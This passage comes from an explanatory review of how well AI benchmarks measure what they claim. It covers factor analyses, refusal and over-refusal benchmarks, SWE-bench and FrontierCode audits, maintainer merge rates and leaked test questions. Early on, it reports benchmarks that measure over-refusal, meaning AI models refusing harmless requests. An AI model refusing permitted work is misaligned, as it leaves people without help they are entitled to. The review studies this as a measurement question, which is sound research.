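where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version in which each model has a single ability for both benchmarks and another in which it has a separate ability for each. They then used both versions to predict results that they had held back. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities raise AUC a lot, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

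| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept (average) | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept (average) | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks helps less than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning as distinct abilities.

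The largest gain is between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues count this as successful discrimination, because over-refusal benchmarks are meant to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss. But a single tendency towards caution could also produce this result. The one-ability version can't represent an inverse relation unless one set of scores is reversed first, so a large gain doesn't prove that there are two independent properties.

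Method had a strong effect, as it did in Thorndike's data. A benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed more closely with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted agreement. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and concept had no positive effect. This may be because AI judges share biases, which would make benchmarks that use them agree whatever their subject.

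The study also found individual benchmarks that may be mislabeled. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (ignoring signs; 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, but a higher score could simply mean that the new model reasons better.

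DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, also correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. This result is less convincing because the researchers chose to test it after seeing its correlations with knowledge benchmarks, whereas the hypothesis about BBQ came from an earlier study. In both cases, a stronger correlation with knowledge is also rather easy to find, since the other bias benchmarks hardly correlate with each other.

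### How to interpret a failure

Poor convergence means that benchmarks with the same label are not interchangeable, so a developer can't replace one refusal benchmark with another and expect the same ranking of models. Each benchmark may still be good, because each may measure a different but legitimate part of the concept. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not be correlated. A safety score could likewise usefully summarise several unrelated behaviours, although users would then need to see the separate results.

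Poor discrimination also has several possible explanations. Reasoning and knowledge may be one ability in language models, the benchmarks may fail to separate them, or something else may raise both scores. The choice of models matters because size could raise both, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. If size accounted for 75% of the variation in scores on both a history benchmark and a chemistry benchmark, and the remaining variation were unrelated, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of √0.75 × √0.75 = 0.75. Yet among models of the same size, history scores would not predict chemistry scores.

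The researchers didn't remove such a general effect but suggest doing so in future work. Their results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the patterns are not limited to one generation of models.

### The latent factor model

Psychologists use latent factor models to work out what lies behind a set of correlations. With a single ability, the model is

score = loading × ability + error

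Each test has its own loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on the ability. When scores depend on several abilities, a score is the sum of each ability times the test's loading on it, plus an error that includes noise and anything peculiar to that test.

Nobody observes the ability, but the correlations between tests reveal the loadings. If we standardise the scores and the ability, and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose three benchmarks A, B and C have correlations of 0.72 (A and B), 0.63 (A and C) and 0.56 (B and C). The loading of A is then

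√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

and the other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.7. The ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in scores on A. The calculation doesn't tell us what the ability is. It could be reasoning, size or a shared scoring format, because the same correlations would follow from each.

A single factor often explains much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They interpret this factor as general capability and conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

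Such a factor would make sense because developers train each model on a broad mixture of text, and a better training run tends to improve many skills at once. In people, too, scores on different mental tests tend to be positively correlated, which led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence called g. But a model also has a known size that affects nearly every score, and researchers who leave size out of a factor analysis may mistake its effect for an ability.

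### Adding model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the abilities earlier studies inferred from benchmark scores partly reflected model size. In a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor, which they named comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models, and size explained 25% of its variation.

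Computer scientists had developed a different method, called observational scaling laws. It uses principal component analysis to find the few combinations of benchmark scores that explain the most variation, and treats these combinations as capabilities. It then uses an S-shaped function of the capabilities to predict performance on another task. Unlike a factor model, principal component analysis has no error term, so its estimates of the capabilities include the peculiarities of individual benchmarks.

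Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Each capability depends partly on size:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The capabilities then determine the scores through loadings, with an error for each test, as in an ordinary factor model. To give the relationship an S shape, Kearns first transforms each accuracy B. Apart from constants that differ by test, the transformed score is

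log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a test with two options, c is 0.5, and accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% become −1.39, 0 and 1.39. Further gains towards 100% count for more and more.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled items. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that parameter count could predict. Parameter count therefore explains some of the agreement between subtasks, but not most of it.

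Kearns fitted five factors with and without size in the model. The results on the transformed scores were:

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Shared variation explained by the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

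CFI, RMSEA and SRMR measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations, and the ordinary factor model is slightly better on all three. The model that includes language model size is better on AIC and BIC, which are based on how probable a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. This shows that knowing a language model's size helps to explain its scores, but not that the capabilities are better defined.

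Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion, but the last row of the table suggests another explanation. In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. After the transformation, the variation was spread over three factors whether or not the model included size. So the dominant factor disappeared because of the S-shaped relationship, not because Kearns controlled for size. The three factors can also be correlated, and those correlations might still reflect a general ability.

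The model's predictions also support it only modestly. Kearns held back one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the held-back subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone.

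Kearns reports that the difference between the first two methods isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). Structured capabilities did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but two equally good methods would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. One subtask, on reasoning about sequences of events, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods clearly beat model size alone, so the scores contain useful information that size doesn't.

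All 19 subtasks are multiple choice, so this experiment can't separate ability from method as Campbell and Fiske recommend. The 4,395 models are also not independent observations, because their leaderboard covers only 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Desai and colleagues allowed for the same problem by resampling whole families of models to calculate their intervals.

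### Do human theories of ability suit language models?

A nomological network needs a theory that predicts which abilities should go together. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which was developed for people. The theory has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top.

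Under this proposal, researchers would write benchmarks for the narrow tasks and combine them into a reasoning score. They would then check whether that score relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If the results conflict with the theory, researchers would have to revise either the benchmarks or the network.

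Freiesleben uses a human theory mainly because people understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense. If they read that a model reasons well, they will expect it to have the related abilities a person would have. A benchmark based on the human network tests that expectation, and a poor fit would be a useful warning that the expectation may be wrong. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ.

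The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Correlations can't show that a test meets this standard. Freiesleben replies that nobody has shown what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and that research on models' internal mechanisms has so far explained only narrow behaviours such as addition. Researchers can already check whether predicted correlations hold, without knowing what causes them.

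Kearns objects to applying theories of human abilities to AI models, because people don't train on text that may include the test questions, and no scaling law predicts a person's performance from a known design parameter. Kearns would instead derive capabilities from the models' own results. Some direct evidence supports this position. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a statistical model with separate factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

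A test designed for people can also pose a different problem to a language model. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of spatial working memory, in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to repeat a search. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened. Eleven volunteers scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. The language models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the boxes. The description contained no new information about the game, so the model mostly had trouble using the image.

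Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same test conditions as people did. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models tested, so the resemblance may grow as models improve, but ten models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend.

Human tests aren't always well validated themselves. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validation, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is much better supported than most, but the evidence comes from studies of people.

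Both positions require researchers to test predicted relations on language models, and they differ mainly on what to do when a prediction fails. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is reasonable given how few benchmark papers offer good evidence of validity. But if researchers always blame the benchmark, no result can count against the human theory. Cronbach and Meehl's own rule was that nobody can go on claiming a test measures a construct when the predictions keep failing.

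## How well do benchmark scores predict performance on real work?

A company choosing a coding model mainly needs to know whether the model with the higher score will do better work, which doesn't require a theory of programming ability. This is a question of criterion validity. Researchers usually measure criterion validity as the correlation, across models, between the scores and the outside result that matters, called the criterion.

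Strong models beat weak ones on most tests and at most kinds of work, so nearly any benchmark will have some criterion validity. A more demanding standard is incremental validity, which is what a benchmark adds to a prediction that already uses a general ability score. One way to calculate it is

incremental validity = R²(general score and benchmark) − R²(general score alone)

where R² is the share of variation in the criterion that the prediction explains. Suppose a general score has a correlation of 0.8 with engineers' ratings of models' work, and a coding benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with the same ratings. The general score alone explains 64% of the variation. If the benchmark and the general score have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, using both explains 64.1%, so the benchmark adds almost nothing. If their correlation is only 0.5, using both explains 76%.

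Correlations don't reveal a level gap, so researchers have to measure that separately.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of the level gap for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark accepts any code change that passes its tests, whereas in a real project a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

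Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means matching the human-written changes. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the issues and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

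Dividing by 0.68 is the right correction if maintainers reject 32% of good changes at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the real gap is larger. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which alone would put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, but the gap is clearly positive throughout that range.

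Near misses explain part of the gap. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Some of the other rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests.

The test results also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

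The study's main limitation is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and an agent could do the same. METR thinks that feedback or better prompting could fix many of the rejected changes, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The 24-point gap therefore measures how far the benchmark overstates the usefulness of a first attempt.

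The reviewing conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would have raised the 68%, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and merge rates rose faster than automated scores in one of the three projects. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

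### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can instead lower a score by rejecting correct solutions. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified described earlier, OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required a particular implementation. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the problem description. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

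Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, checked 40 of the 85 issues that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of them invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's later audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, implies that at least 16% is faulty. Brand and Denain had tried to be strict so that their estimate would be an upper limit, so even careful reviewers can miss many faults.

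METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The groups also used different targets. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests would reject a solution that worked, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular change. SWE-bench Verified can therefore understate how often a model writes working code and overstate how often it writes code that a project would accept.

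When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

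Some of the faults, such as tests that are too strict or prompts that leave out requirements, lower scores. Tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

The pass rates show that models can also pass many broken tasks. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little probably don't account for all of these passes, so the model may also have guessed some hidden requirements or been trained on the solutions.

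To work out the error in a model's score, a developer needs to know which tasks the model passed and whether its solutions were right, not just how many tasks were faulty. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it would show whether the faults change the models' ranking or only their scores.

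### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

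The grading goes well beyond ordinary tests. For example, it runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect the bug. It can also limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges qualities such as readability. For some tasks, it also adapts the tests to the names the agent has chosen, which avoids the "get_annotation" problem.

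One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so a test of the output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, so the maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker.

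A FrontierCode score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. None of these scores estimates how often a maintainer would merge the model's work in general.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses tasks from 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. Its tasks also require larger changes. Eight models had the following scores on it and on the previous version:

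| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

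FrontierCode's criteria resemble real merge decisions more closely than SWE-bench's tests do, but they are still a proxy. Maintainers wrote them in advance, and a language model applies some of them. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they don't compare FrontierCode's grades with maintainers' decisions on the finished code. A study like METR's could make that comparison, but it would have to allow for disagreement between maintainers, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged.

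### What people achieve with a model

Coding benchmarks usually score what an agent produces by itself. When people rely on a model for advice, the result also depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of medical advice. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except those in the control group, who could use any source they liked.

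When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

The models had the same medical knowledge in both settings, so the gap of about 60 points in identifying conditions came from the interaction between the person and the model. A person may leave out an important symptom or fail to recognise the best of several suggestions. Medical exams don't test for either problem, and the researchers found that standard medical benchmarks did not predict these failures. Simulated patients did not predict them either, which matters because developers might use simulations as a cheap substitute for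 a trial.

All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask more questions before answering or give clearer advice, so the 60 points shouldn't be applied to current systems. But for any model that people consult, the target is the outcome of the whole process, and a test of the model alone measures only part of that process.

### Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers often check a benchmark against other tests that seem closer to practical use. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this for four common-sense benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA) and for a revised version of each that was meant to correct its faults. They tested 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

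The researchers compared the scores with results on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. For example, False Beliefs tests whether a model can track a character's mistaken beliefs, and TRIP tests whether it can track physical changes in a story. Others involve sarcasm, indirect requests or the timing of events.

Some correlations were high, such as the rank correlation of 0.88 between WinoGrande scores and results on False Beliefs. But for most of the other tasks the correlations were weak or inconsistent, and for implicature (what a speaker implies without saying) several were negative. On average, a model's rank differed by about six places between a commonsense benchmark and one of the eight tasks. Two random orderings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks were not much better than chance at predicting a model's rank on the tasks.

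The researchers then tested for incremental validity by controlling for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science. No correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models and this many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

Their other test gave a more favourable result for two tasks. They fitted a predictor to five of the families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family. With only size and the three other benchmarks as inputs, R² for accuracy on False Beliefs was about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average result every time. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense scores do contain some useful information about these tasks, although the gain for False Beliefs looks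 especially large because the starting prediction was so poor.

Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35. Rewording questions or removing bad ones can make a benchmark fairer without making it more useful for choosing a model.

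The tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests, so the study provides little direct evidence about real work. Some are also very small. One has only 31 questions, so each model's score has a standard error of up to 9 points. This noise would weaken any correlation.

### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined four of these "economic" benchmarks: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), and two tests of agents that use tools. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It had 421 model configurations with enough scores to include, some of which could be the same model with different reasoning settings. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

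Zhu first used factor analysis to test whether the economic benchmarks share something that the other eight lack, and found that they do not. After adjusting for release date, Zhu identified only one factor using parallel analysis, a standard method for deciding how many factors to keep. The method keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than a factor in random data of the same size would. A second factor needed a value of 1.57 to pass and reached only 0.91.

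Zhu extracted three factors anyway. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In the second test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their simple average or the three factors. The factors predicted better. With scores measured in standard deviations, the average squared error fell from about 0.225 to 0.187, an improvement of 0.037 with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. R² rose from 0.771 to 0.808. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks individually.

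Zhu gives two reasons why the tests give different results. Parallel analysis requires a second factor to explain a lot of variation, while the predictive test can detect an improvement of a few hundredths. A sample of 96 is also small for finding factors but large enough to compare prediction errors. So a second ability could be too weak for parallel analysis to detect and still improve predictions.

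The tests also measure different things. The predictive test shows that a single average misses some of the information in the full set of benchmarks, but not that the economic benchmarks contain information the others lack. The better the other scores predict an economic benchmark, the less information it adds. The same method improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks by even more, 0.048 on average, so the effect isn't specific to economic tasks.

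A single ability may be enough to explain the improvement. If all the benchmarks measure the same ability but some are much less noisy, a prediction that gives those more weight would beat a simple average of them all. Zhu's three factors allow such unequal weights. The result also held only for linear prediction methods. It reversed for methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

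Zhu acknowledges that testing whether the four economic benchmarks add anything new would require either an outside criterion or withholding all four together. For example, a company could have experts rate 50 models' work on its own projects, predict those ratings from a general score, and then measure how much R² rises when GDPval is added as a predictor. That increase is the incremental validity a buyer would care about, but the leaderboard doesn't contain the ratings needed to calculate it.

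### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly the same score, usually because they have solved almost everything in it. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more often saturated. Saturation lowers a benchmark's measured correlation with performance on real work, even if the benchmark was once an excellent predictor.

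The item response model described earlier shows how this happens. In that model, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose three AI models with abilities of 3, 4 and 5 each take two 500-question tests.

| | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Difference between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test (difficulty 0) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| Hard test (difficulty 4) | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |

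On the easy test, the difference between the top two models is only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could fairly easily reverse their order. On the hard test, it is 7.7 times its standard error. The models are equally far apart in ability in both cases, but noise makes up much more of the variation in the easy test's scores, so those scores would correlate less with the models' performance at work.

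Faulty problems make a benchmark saturate below 100%. If the tests for 16% of SWE-bench Verified problems reject correct solutions, a model that solves every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Most of the remaining room for improvement was on faulty problems, where a higher score could reflect luckier guesses or better knowledge of the original solution.

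Scores can also bunch together in the middle of the scale. On FrontierCode 1.1, the eight models in the table above were within 10.7 points of one another, although none scored above 55%. On version 2.0, they were spread over 27.8 points. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder were only 0.6 points apart on the old version and 4.3 points apart on the new one. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.83, and SWE-2's fall from third to sixth accounts for most of the difference between them. The wider spread makes the new ranking less sensitive to noise, but only a comparison with real merge decisions could show that it is the better predictor.

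Correlations also fall when the models really are similar. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a benchmark has a correlation of r with the criterion among all models, its correlation among a more uniform group is

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the group's spread in benchmark scores divided by the spread among all models. This assumes that the criterion rises with the score at the same rate in both groups, with the same amount of scatter. With r = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.26. The benchmark is no worse than before, but the models' scores now differ so little that other influences on their work matter more.

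Leaderboards often include models released over several years, and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, which raises the correlation between almost any two measures. A buyer usually chooses between a few recent models released within months of one another, so it is risky to apply a correlation from a large leaderboard to that choice. Zhu recommends comparing models within a single release window, where general improvement over time can't produce the correlation.

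A harder benchmark would help if the leading models differ in ability and the old questions no longer show the difference. If the models are nearly equal, no benchmark will separate them reliably, and a buyer loses little by choosing the cheaper one. To find out, the buyer can give the models the same sample of real work and have people assess the results without knowing which model produced them.

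## How much do leaked questions and selective reporting inflate benchmark scores?

The model that scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro must have passed some broken tasks, possibly because it had trained on their solutions. Training data can inflate a benchmark score by including the benchmark's own questions, or by including so many similar tasks that the model gets better at the benchmark than at the ability it is meant to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls training on the test questions "benchleaking" and distinguishes it from "benchmaxxing", which covers training on similar examples, tuning to the answer format and guessing what a grader rewards. A developer can also inflate a score without extra training by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

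### Comparing public questions with new ones

Researchers estimate inflation by writing new questions that are as hard as the public ones and that no model can have seen. They then subtract a model's score on the new questions from its score on the public ones. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 74% on the new ones, the estimated inflation is 6 percentage points.

This difference contains more than inflation. It equals

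inflation of the public score − inflation of the new score + difference in difficulty

The middle term is what the model learned in training that helps only with questions of this kind, including the new ones. Practice on similar tasks tends to raise both scores, so much of its effect cancels. The last term is the difference in scores for a model with no exposure to either set.

If the new questions are even slightly harder than the public ones, the drop in score can look like evidence of a leak. In the item response model described earlier, suppose the public questions have a difficulty of 0 and the new ones 0.3, and that no model has seen either set. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50.0% on the public questions and 42.6% on the new ones, an apparent inflation of 7.4 points. A model with an ability of 3 scores 95.3% and 93.7%, a difference of only 1.6 points. Weaker models can therefore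 look more contaminated than strong ones.

*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a correction for a related estimate, which compares a model's accuracy on the questions it seems to recognise with its accuracy on the rest. Easy questions are more likely to recur online, so a model would probably do better on the questions it recognises even if seeing them hadn't helped. The correction is to measure each question's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly, then resample the two groups until they are equally hard. The reference models must predate the benchmark or have training data that someone has checked.

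The size of the inflation is also not enough to determine how many questions leaked, as *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out. Suppose a random sample of the questions leaks and the model learns all of their answers. If the model could solve half of the benchmark unaided, leaking 10% of the questions would add about 5 points to its score. Leaking half of the questions would add about the same amount if the model could solve 90% unaided.

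### New versions of ImageNet and GSM8K

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, and might gradually have adapted their methods to those test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

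Recht and colleagues found that each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptation to the old images had caused the drop, we'd expect recent improvements to be smaller on the new images. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. In the item response example, going from an ability of 0 to 3 also raises the new score more than the public score, by 51.1 points compared with 45.3, a ratio of 1.13.

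Language models train on far more of the web, so leaks are a bigger concern for them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version of GSM8K called GSM1k. Human writers saw example problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. The researchers checked that people solved the two sets at similar rates and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps. They also asked people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group that included four GSM8K problems. People succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

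Some models did much worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. Other model families had gaps close to zero. Most of the gaps have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points for a single model isn't good evidence of a leak.

Here too, eleven of the models with large drops, with gaps of 4.3 to 8.0 points, rank in the same order on both tests except for one adjacent pair. This is partly because their gaps are similar. The largest gap Zhang, Da and colleagues found could put a model ahead of an uninflated one that was really 7 points better.

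### What rewording a question can reveal

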